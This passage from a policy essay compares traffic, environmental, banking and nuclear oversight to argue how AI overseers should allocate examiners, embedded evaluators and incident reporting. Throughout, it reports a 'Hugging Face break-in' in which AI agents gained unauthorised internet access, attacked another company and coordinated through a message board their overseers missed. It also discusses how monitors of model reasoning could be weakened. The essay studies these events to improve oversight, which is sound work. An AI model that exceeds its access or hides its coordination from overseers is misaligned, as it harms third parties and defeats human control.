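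Drivers on an announced section had roughly a 20–24% chance of passing a working radar, compared with 1–2% at other times. Speeding fell by about 2% to 19%, depending on the road and the statistical method. So at least four in five of those who would have sped still did, even though detection had become more than ten times as likely. Real people do not all change their behavior at the same probability of detection, so an overseer should not expect six companies to do so.

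The Belgian police behaved much as the theory recommends when their budget grew. In 2002 they issued more than twice as many tickets as in 2000, and the share of time slots with an announced control rose from 1.2% to about 6%. The chance of detection during each control stayed roughly the same.

Announced checks also fail if the people being checked can avoid them by moving. Belgian drivers had little reason to do so, because the alternative was slow country roads with traffic lights. An AI developer might find it easier to shift risky work to a subsidiary, another country, or an internal project that the checks do not cover. Close monitoring should therefore apply to a whole company instead of one named model. Choosing the closely monitored companies by yearly lottery would share the burden, provided that each company stays in the group long enough for examiners to learn its systems.

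### Closer checks after a violation

An overseer can also use past behaviour to decide who gets closer checks. According to *Regulatory dealing*, American firms comply with pollution rules much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it finds and the expected penalties are small compared with the cost of complying. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington suggested that basing checks on past behaviour could explain this.

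*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes Harrington's model, in which one group of firms faces more frequent inspections and larger fines than the other. A firm caught breaking the rules moves into the stricter group and can return to the ordinary one by complying. The chance to return gives firms in the stricter group a reason to comply beyond avoiding the fine.

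In the developer example, suppose a developer in the ordinary group has a 20% chance of being caught each year, and is then only warned and moved to the strict group. Each year in the strict group, it has a 40% chance of being checked. It loses 2 if the check finds a violation and returns to the ordinary group if not. The expected loss is 0.8, less than the gain of 1 from cutting corners, so the penalty alone would not deter anyone. A developer that keeps cutting corners in the strict group makes 0.2 a year and never leaves. One that complies gains nothing for 2.5 years on average, then returns to the ordinary group and gains 1 a year by cutting corners for about five years before being caught again. Its long-run average is 0.67 a year, which is more than 0.2, so it complies while it is in the strict group.

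At any time about a third of the ten developers would be in the strict group and complying. The detection probabilities total only 2.7, slightly less than under the even division that deterred nobody, but this scheme secures less compliance than the announced concentration on six. Its main advantage appears when developers differ, because one that always complies never enters the strict group and so takes up no close monitoring. A lottery would often assign close monitoring to such a developer.

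The evidence for Harrington's idea is mixed. In a laboratory experiment by Cason and Gangadharan, people playing the part of firms did not change their behaviour between situations as sharply as the model predicts, which the researchers attribute to people's limited ability to calculate. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the result depends heavily on assuming that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows their costs, and may not hold if those assumptions are false. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

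The model also works only if companies plan years ahead. A paper company may find five years of light monitoring worth waiting for, but a frontier developer could gain or lose its lead several times in that period. An overseer of AI developers would need to check them every few months, with rules that move them between groups just as quickly.

An extra hour of monitoring does not always do the most good at the companies with the most past violations. Garvie and Keeler modelled pollution control by a regulator with limited resources and found that firms with higher compliance costs should usually receive a larger share of enforcement. But Shimshack and Ward (2019) doubt that a regulator trying to minimise violations should automatically be harsher on frequent violators. Such a regulator should direct extra effort to the companies most likely to respond. In the developer example, a company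 that gained 3 from cutting corners would do so even if it were certain to lose 2. More checks would detect its violations without preventing them, and the same time would deter more violations elsewhere. Stopping such a company would take a larger penalty or a restriction.

For an AI overseer, the strongest argument for following up past violations is the information they provide. A company that missed one misconfigured test environment may well have others, which justifies checking it more closely even if the threat of closer checks deters nobody.

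### Accidents and AI systems

Deterrence works only on someone who knows about the penalty and can choose to avoid it. Developers meet both conditions, but a penalty can't deter an accident because nobody decides to have one. Anthropic did not know that its test environments were connected to the internet, so no threat could have made it disconnect them that day. A large enough penalty for configuration errors will still make a company pay someone to check the configuration beforehand, but even a careful checker will miss some errors.

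Deterrence is harder to apply to AI systems than to companies. An agent pays no fine. Its developer can train it to avoid certain behaviour, but it is unknown whether the agent then weighs the risk of detection against the gain, as the economic model assumes companies do. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason for caution about relying on deterrence. Because the agents had misunderstood the scoring, they had nothing to gain from the attack, so any chance of a penalty should have deterred them if they had understood their situation. An overseer who relied on deterrence would have needed to know what the agents wrongly believed.

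It is therefore safer to treat AI systems like possible accidents and divide staff according to the harm that close examination would avert. The theory of crackdowns then applies to the companies that run the systems. A small office can combine the two approaches by first assigning examiners to the most dangerous system, which in the original example leaves 3.6 people for the other nine. If the main worry about those nine is accidents, it makes sense to spread the remaining people evenly. If the main worry is developers cutting corners, an even division may leave every developer with too little monitoring to make it comply, and it would be better to announce close checks on a few.

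The two purposes also call for different timing. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a regulator that inspects a firm both to learn about its quality and to give it a reason to maintain that quality. Reviews on a fixed schedule suit a regulator that mainly wants information, while one that mainly wants to influence the firm should inspect at random times, so that the firm never has a safe moment to slack off. Regular checks are good enough for finding a misconfigured server, because the fault does not depend on when inspectors visit.

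### What bank examiners' hours show

Banking has better evidence on these questions than AI because the US Federal Reserve records how many hours its examiners spend on each banking company. Examiners spend more time on troubled banks, so closely supervised banks could fail more often even if supervision helps. Researchers have therefore had to look for differences in attention that are unrelated to a bank's condition.

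*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses the way the Federal Reserve divides its work among twelve districts, each with its own supervisory staff. A medium-sized bank may be among the largest in one district, while a similar bank in another district is smaller than many others there. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, the five largest banks in a district receive 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than similar-sized banks outside the top five in their own districts.

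Hirtle and colleagues matched the top banks with similar ones from other districts. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans, less volatile results and smaller losses of performance in industry downturns, yet they did not grow more slowly or make less profit. Shareholders may still have earned less in exchange for the added safety, because Hirtle noted in an earlier summary that these banks' shares had lower risk and correspondingly lower returns. The study is encouraging for close monitoring in general, but because it compares similar banks, it does not show whether supervisors should move hours from small banks to large ones.

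Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, address that question directly. They built a model in which supervisors divide a fixed number of hours among banks, and fitted it to the Federal Reserve's records. To isolate the effect of supervision, they used three reasons why a bank might get more or fewer hours than its own condition explains:

- Other banks in the same district needed attention.
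- The bank ranked among the largest in its district, as in the study by Hirtle and colleagues.
- The bank was small and sound enough for an examination every two years instead of every year, so its hours bunched in the examination years.

All three gave similar results. Doubling the hours spent on a bank reduced its chance of severe stress (outright failure or a failing supervisory rating) in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For banks that already had one of the two worst ratings, the reduction was about 8 points. Extra hours therefore helped most at banks already known to be in trouble, which supports ranking before dividing staff.

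Supervisors spent more than three times as many hours on the banks with the worst ratings as on those with the best. But Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this response to risk was about 30% weaker than it would have been if supervisors had given safe and risky banks equal weight. They suggest that supervisors may overestimate the small chance that a safe bank will fail, or underestimate the larger chance that a risky one will. Examiners of AI could easily overestimate the risk at a famous, well-run company in the same way.

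After the 2007–09 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about 50% and roughly halved the share of hours spent on smaller banks. So smaller banks lost about a quarter of their supervisory hours even though the total grew. Risk fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones, so the average bank became riskier.

That does not make the change a mistake, because an average counts a village bank the same as a giant bank whose failure can damage the whole economy. Eisenbach and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off was worthwhile. In the example of ten AI systems, moving from the even division to the best one also reduces the average share of harm averted per system, from 39% to 26%, but raises the total harm averted from 57 to 104. An overseer who concentrates staff on major developers should expect more incidents at minor ones and should warn ministers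 beforehand, since each incident will look like a failure of oversight.

Another reason to focus on large banks was that they take fewer hours to supervise relative to their size. A bank 10% larger needs only about 6% more hours for the same effect. If this held over a wide range, a bank ten times as large would need only about four times the hours, while ten small banks would need ten times. Large AI companies may offer a similar saving, because an examiner who has learned a company's internal tools can use that knowledge on all its models. No comparable measurement exists for AI, and a company whose tools change every week would offer a smaller saving.

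Kandrac and Schlusche (2019) studied the effect of a sudden loss of supervisors. As Eisenbach and colleagues describe it, supervisory staff unexpectedly quit when their local office moved, for reasons unrelated to the condition of the institutions they supervised. Those institutions then took more risk. This is strong evidence that supervision had been restraining them, but the loss of staff affected a whole region, so the study is more useful for judging the harm from vacancies than for deciding how to divide staff between large and small institutions.

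Together, the three studies support spending more hours where failure would do the most damage, but they also show that the companies losing those hours become riskier. It is uncertain how far the numbers apply to AI. Bank supervisors can measure failure and have decades of records on thousands of institutions. No one could estimate a comparable effect for AI today, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and the worst outcomes have not happened.

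Eisenbach and colleagues found that average bank distress was higher partly because supervisory staff were scarcer in some Federal Reserve districts than in others, so some of their hours would have done more good in another district. AI overseers have a similar problem on a larger scale. The EU's AI Office, AISI and CAISI each have their own staff, and all three want to examine the same few companies. If they accepted some of each other's tests, they could use the saved hours on developers that none of them now examines.

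Emergencies put the most pressure on broad monitoring. When banks are in distress, Eisenbach (2016) reports, supervisors take hours from small banks but not from large ones. An AI overseer would face the same pressure after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. In the original example, moving all 3.6 remaining examiners to the dangerous system would avert another 3.4 units of harm there but allow 8.2 more at the other nine. Even if the emergency doubled the harm that system could do, the best response would be to move only about 1.2 examiners.

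## Placing inspectors inside an AI company

Examiners assigned full-time to one company can work from their own office or the company's. Working from outside is easier to arrange, but examiners then depend on the documents the company sends and the version of a model it lets them test. For decades, American nuclear and banking regulators have stationed staff inside the plants and banks they oversee, and AI companies began to admit outside examiners in a similar way in autumn 2026.

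### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. It started the programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The inspectors are NRC employees who report to a regional office, so the plant's managers have no say over their pay or promotion. Federal rules require the plant to give them an office and "unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is on the way.

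A resident inspector typically starts the day by visiting the control room and reading the plant's records of new faults. The inspector may spend the rest of the day watching a safety test, checking a repaired pump or sitting in on a managers' meeting. Two inspectors can't be expert in everything, so specialists from the regional office visit to examine subjects such as fire protection and radiation safety.

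The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives every plant a baseline programme of inspections, however good its record. It grades findings by their importance to safety, from green (least serious) through white and yellow to red, and anything above green normally brings extra inspection. Worse results bring more of it, and a plant whose overall performance the NRC judges unacceptable is not allowed to run. An AI overseer needs escalation triggers of this kind. Because the NRC publishes its triggers, managers know beforehand what a bad finding will lead to, and inspectors don't have to argue for more hours each time.

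Resident inspectors do not operate the reactor. If they see a danger, they tell the plant's operators and call their own managers, and the NRC can order a shutdown. An inspector may stay at one site for up to seven years, which is long enough to learn the plant well. The limit exists because inspectors who work alongside the same staff for decades may become less willing to question them.

How much to inspect is partly a political choice. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to look for ways to make its inspections more efficient, and a presidential order of May 2025 told it to revise its reactor oversight to reduce "unnecessary burdens". An AI overseer that copies the baseline programme can expect similar pressure after a few years without serious incidents.

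### Examiners at large banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assign permanent teams to the largest American banks, and some examiners have desks inside the banks. The teams read internal risk reports, question managers and examine one subject at a time in detail, such as lending or computer security. The studies of examiner hours described earlier suggest that this attention makes banks safer.

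Examiners mostly act by telling a bank in writing to correct a problem. If the bank doesn't, supervisors can lower its rating, restrict its growth or issue a legally binding order. Most of this correspondence is confidential, which makes bankers more willing to hand over embarrassing documents, but outsiders can't tell whether the supervisors are being too lenient until a bank fails.

### Two failures with inspectors in place

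In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Over several years, boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water inside.

Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout and had seen some of the symptoms. Acid deposits were clogging the building's air coolers, and rust was blocking filters, which staff had to change far more often than usual. A plant report from 2000 contained a photograph of rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and the NRC's inspector general later found that the report had been available to inspectors. Nobody put these signs together. The plant had good ratings, and the regional office was busy with plants it considered more troubled.

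In 2001, after another plant had found serious cracks in the same part of the reactor, NRC staff drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the end of March, and the NRC agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced this decision. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about the condition of the lid.

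Supervisors had seen much more at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had put a lot of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's review of its own conduct, published in April 2023, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2020 and 2021, supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about them until late 2022.

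In August 2022 supervisors lowered the bank's rating and began drafting an agreement requiring improvements. They had not finished it seven months later, when customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. Staff told reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The reviewers also faulted supervisors for not fully appreciating how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. Supervisors might have acted faster if they had understood this better.

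Hiring more examiners helps when dangers go unnoticed, but it does little when people notice them and fail to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that examiners notice 80% of serious faults and the company corrects a quarter of those in time. That means 20% of all serious faults are corrected in time. Hiring enough examiners to notice 95% would raise this only to 24%, while deadlines and penalties that doubled the share corrected would raise it to 40%. OpenAI staff failed both to act and to notice before the Hugging Face break-in, when they let a test continue after an alert and later missed the agents' new message board.

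### METR at Anthropic

Until 2026, most outside examiners tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal them. Even tests of a finished model can come too early to check its safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

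On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access like that of an employee. The company says it did this because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, as some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. METR can examine that information and publish its conclusions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors in large banks.

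Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material.

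METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Without customer data, it probably has difficulty examining directly how customers misuse Claude. The architecture could matter too, for example if a design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken any monitor that relies on reading the reasoning. METR could report only that it was unable to settle such a question.

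Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only organisation in the highest tier. Reviews by "independent evaluators" can therefore differ in how much information the evaluators received and whether they needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

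### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that his company would also give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. The company said these organisations will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

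Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest placement whose terms are known in detail. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or later models. The staff will study whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when employees use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

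The terms for Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, are the most detailed. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They can read models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts of earlier runs. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and they will publish what they asked for and what they got. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

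| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months; free discussion only with approved employees |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
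| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The restrictions on conversation may do more harm than the short timetable. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An examiner who could read them might find out that engineers had doubts about a test months before anyone wrote a report on it.

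Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these terms, welcomes the assessments but notes that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, apparently for improperly sharing information during work with an outside group. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give the remaining staff a reason to say little.

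OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It plans a second assessment with Transluce in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with broader access, which is some evidence for the last claim. But Altman promised employee-like access without calling it a distant goal, and the November terms do not provide it.

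### A scale of depth

An outsider can't tell from words such as "deep access" how much an evaluator has checked. In January 2026 AVERI, a new institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed a scale for this. Its framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and 47 co-authors, defines four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

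At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. Levels 2 and 3 give them more access and time, so they can check more of it themselves. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. It would suit an international treaty, under which each country would want proof that the others' laboratories were not hiding anything. Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

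The assessments by Apollo and Transluce look closest to level 1, because each has a set subject and an end date. METR's work at Anthropic is probably nearer level 2, since it covers the company's practices as well as its models. It falls well short of level 4 because Anthropic has closed some areas to METR, and METR has to rely largely on logs that Anthropic's own systems produce.

Higher audit levels take more staff, so an overseer has to match the level to the risk tier. A company with one moderately dangerous model may need only a level 1 audit every year. Davis-Besse is a reason to use a higher level for the most dangerous systems. The NRC relied on false statements about the reactor lid, and a level 1 audit would have relied on them too.

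### What six people can examine

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Whether he is right depends on what the six people try to do.

Six people working 1,600 hours a year supply 9,600 hours. If they spend a quarter of that on writing, meetings and disputes over redactions, 7,200 hours remain, which is more than the 5,760 the EU's AI Office could give to each of five companies. METR lists an exercise in which one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. At 40 hours a week, that took about 120 hours, so the six could complete 60 exercises of that length in a year if they spent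 all 7,200 hours on them.

The inspectors could not read everything. Reading the 140,000 test runs in Anthropic's own review would take them more than three years at ten minutes per run. They also could not keep watch at night, because staffing one post around the clock would take nearly all of them.

The table shows one way to spend the 7,200 hours. It assumes one hour for each of the roughly 50 transcripts that Anthropic's software passes to a person each week, and two hours to inspect the boundary of each of 500 tests.

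| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Rereading the transcripts that reach Anthropic's reviewers | 2,600 |
| Ten three-week exercises to find weaknesses in monitoring | 1,200 |
| Inspecting test environments before use | 1,000 |
| Checking the evidence behind two company risk reports | 1,200 |
| Investigating incidents and talking privately to employees | 1,200 |

Rereading the transcripts would show whether Anthropic's reviewers judge alarms sensibly, but it would take the largest share of the team's time and reveal nothing about alarms that never reached a person. The team could reread half the transcripts and use the 1,300 hours saved to look for what the software misses. Time for incidents is harder to cut because nobody can predict when an examiner will need it.

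The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had no such reserve. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, reports that the three investigators had six days on site, and that OpenAI at first offered only two. If they worked eight-hour days, they had 144 hours between them, or about seven minutes for each of the 1,200 agents. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

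An examiner on a short stay spends much of it learning the system. If that takes 400 hours, as assumed earlier, a Transluce employee at OpenAI for six weeks would leave after about 240 hours, still learning. An Apollo employee there for four months would have about 130 productive hours left. The real figures are surely better, because both groups study a narrow subject and Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, but the comparison suggests that one long placement is better than several short ones.

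Replacing one of the six people every four months would give each a two-year term and always leave five who know the company. Each year's three newcomers would together spend 1,200 hours learning, an eighth of the team's total hours. A seven-year term, as at nuclear plants, seems too long for an industry where friendships form quickly and an examiner may well go on to work for a nearby company.

### The case for supervision

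The legal scholar Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise frontier AI developers much as they supervise banks. Under supervision, officials have continuing access to a company and can use their discretion to demand changes, even if the company has broken no specific rule. Embedded evaluators have similar access, but they are private organisations and have no authority to demand changes.

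The argument starts from the premise that good rules are hard to write in advance. A legislator in 2025 could hardly have written a rule about AI agents that leave each other messages on a shared internal service. A rule requiring companies to take "reasonable care" would apply, but a court would decide what it meant long after the damage was done. A supervisor who learned of the messages in June 2026 could have asked OpenAI to cut all outside connections that week.

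Supervisors also learn things that no company will volunteer in a public report. A supervisor who knows several companies can notice that a fault at one probably exists at another, and can tell the second company to check for it without naming the first. Over time this knowledge should lead to better rules, which need less discretion to apply.

But supervision depends heavily on the judgement of the people who do it. A supervisor who saw OpenAI's June alert might also have let the test go on. Officials can abuse their discretion too. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 is an example of what companies fear when officials can act without published criteria. A supervisor should therefore have to give its reasons in writing, and a company should be able to appeal, though the most urgent orders have to take effect first.

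#### No power to enforce

An embedded evaluator who finds a dangerous fault can ask the company to correct it and can publish the finding, but cannot stop a training run. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that any of the companies in METR's earlier review could have withdrawn partway through. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

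The nuclear model partly answers this objection, because resident inspectors rely on the NRC's powers rather than their own. Evaluators at an AI company similarly need to be able to report to someone who can act. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. That committee is meant to be independent of management, but it is still part of OpenAI's structure. A stronger arrangement would let evaluators take a serious finding to a public regulator if the company has not dealt with it within a fixed time, perhaps two days for a fault that is still putting outsiders at risk.

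In the meantime, publishing findings can have some effect, since a regulator such as the AI Office could treat a published finding as grounds for a formal request, and courts can use it too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had lost control of its models in about 80 incidents. But publication works slowly. One of OpenAI's September principles for assessors gives companies time to fix a problem before the public hears of it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, provided the evaluator sets the deadline.

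#### Companies choose their evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both decide which evaluators to admit, and experts quoted by Reuters see this as a threat to independence. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company, even if nobody asks for that. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee, although it says it screens for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

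The companies can point to some protections against conflicts of interest. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in it, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI except to cover computing, equipment and office space. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which may be very useful to OpenAI but is not inspection.

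A better solution is for someone other than the company to choose the evaluators. In an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned pollution auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, instead of letting each plant hire its own. They also rechecked some of the auditors' readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. An AI regulator could similarly keep a list of qualified evaluators, charge companies a levy and assign the teams itself. With so few qualified groups, choosing at random would make little difference at first, but taking the decision away from the company would still help.

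#### Capture

Examiners can come to see a company's problems the way its managers do. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision before the financial crisis. People he interviewed described examiners who deferred to the banks, some within weeks of arriving. Rotating examiners helps, as does a waiting period before an examiner can take a job at the company. Senior American bank examiners have to wait a year, and OpenAI's published protocols for its assessors also include a "cool off" period.

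Rotating inspectors cannot prevent capture that results from the terms of their contract. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the page. This is a problem even if nothing suggests distortion, because readers can't know what an unconstrained author would have written. Anthropic therefore improved on this arrangement by giving up its veto. An overseer could go further and have a second team, with no relationships inside the company, recheck a few of the resident team's conclusions each year.

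#### Leaks

AI companies worry that evaluators will reveal trade secrets or lose them to hackers. The worry is reasonable, because attackers have already stolen from one evaluator, METR. They took an access key for public models from a computer that a researcher had set up personally. METR (2026) reports that the damage was limited to that key, and that it has since tightened its rules on keeping credentials outside its own systems. Someone who stole METR's access to Anthropic could do much more damage.

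Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks by limiting who can see sensitive information. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and only a few of its staff can see the strictest level. Embedding evaluators in the company also helps. The six people at Anthropic work on the company's laptops, so sensitive files can stay on the company's systems. A company that already trusts thousands of employees with such files adds little risk by admitting six more people, if it vets them as carefully.

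Secrecy becomes a problem when it covers the conclusions as well as the evidence. In its earlier review, METR let companies redact any non-public information about themselves and told readers about a redaction only when it thought the redaction mattered greatly to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. Evaluators should instead mark every redaction and state its general subject, which reveals very little and lets readers judge how much is missing.

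#### The burden on small firms

A resident team costs much the same whether a company is large or small. If each of six examiners costs $500,000 a year including overheads, the team costs $3 million a year. That is 0.6% of revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold, but 30% for a start-up with $10 million. The company's engineers also have to spend time answering the examiners' questions, and a start-up may have only ten engineers.

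This is a good argument against placing inspectors in every AI company, which few people propose. Small research reactors have no resident inspectors, and small banks get occasional examinations instead of a permanent team. The hard case is a small company with a very dangerous model. A public levy on the largest developers could pay for the small company's examiners, and two might be enough if it has only one system.

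## Overseeing many systems through reports, random samples and automated checks

Most AI developers will never have a resident examiner, and the few that do run far more agents than six people can follow. Broad monitoring has to cover everything these examiners don't, with only a few hours per company. Reports, random samples and automated checks each miss different things, so staff can use one to check another.

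### Published frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies mostly on reports. It requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company tests for catastrophic capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight. With each new model, the company must also summarise its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue a company must have for these duties to apply.

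Reading frameworks takes little staff time. An examiner who compares five of them will notice if one company leaves out a step that the other four take. Companies must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, so the examiner can follow later versions by reading the changes.

Companies largely choose what to promise, which is a weakness of this approach. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company with a modest framework can comply more easily than one with an ambitious one. A document also can't show whether staff follow it. Two California laws signed in September 2026 begin to address this by creating a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring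 independent audits, assessments*.

### Incident reports

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophe, as well as tampering with model weights or loss of control of a model if either results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get past controls also counts, but only if this demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

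*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the Hugging Face break-in met this threshold. About 700 agents had joined an attack on another company, but nobody had died or been injured. Overseers can learn most from near misses like this, because they happen more often than catastrophes and there is still time to act on them.

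The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. OpenAI's agents began their attack on 11 July, and the company found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. If the law had applied, the report would have been due on 4 August, 24 days after the attack began. After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would help, because developers can only report incidents they discover.

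In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations, released in November, would widen the reporting duty and shorten the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These changes need new legislation. A report written in two days will contain mistakes, but SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports.

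The EU's code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The break-in appears to fall under the five-day deadline, but this is uncertain because of a dispute over whether the AI Act covers testing before release.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that supervision after the event can still manage risk once AI acts autonomously. They argue that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while customers may not know the limitations, so no single company can write a complete report. The objection is strongest for harm that happens quickly and only once, and weaker for faults that recur. For example, OpenAI's agents had already gained internet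 access during training in late May, and reporting this promptly might have led somebody to close the route before July.

### Sorting the reports

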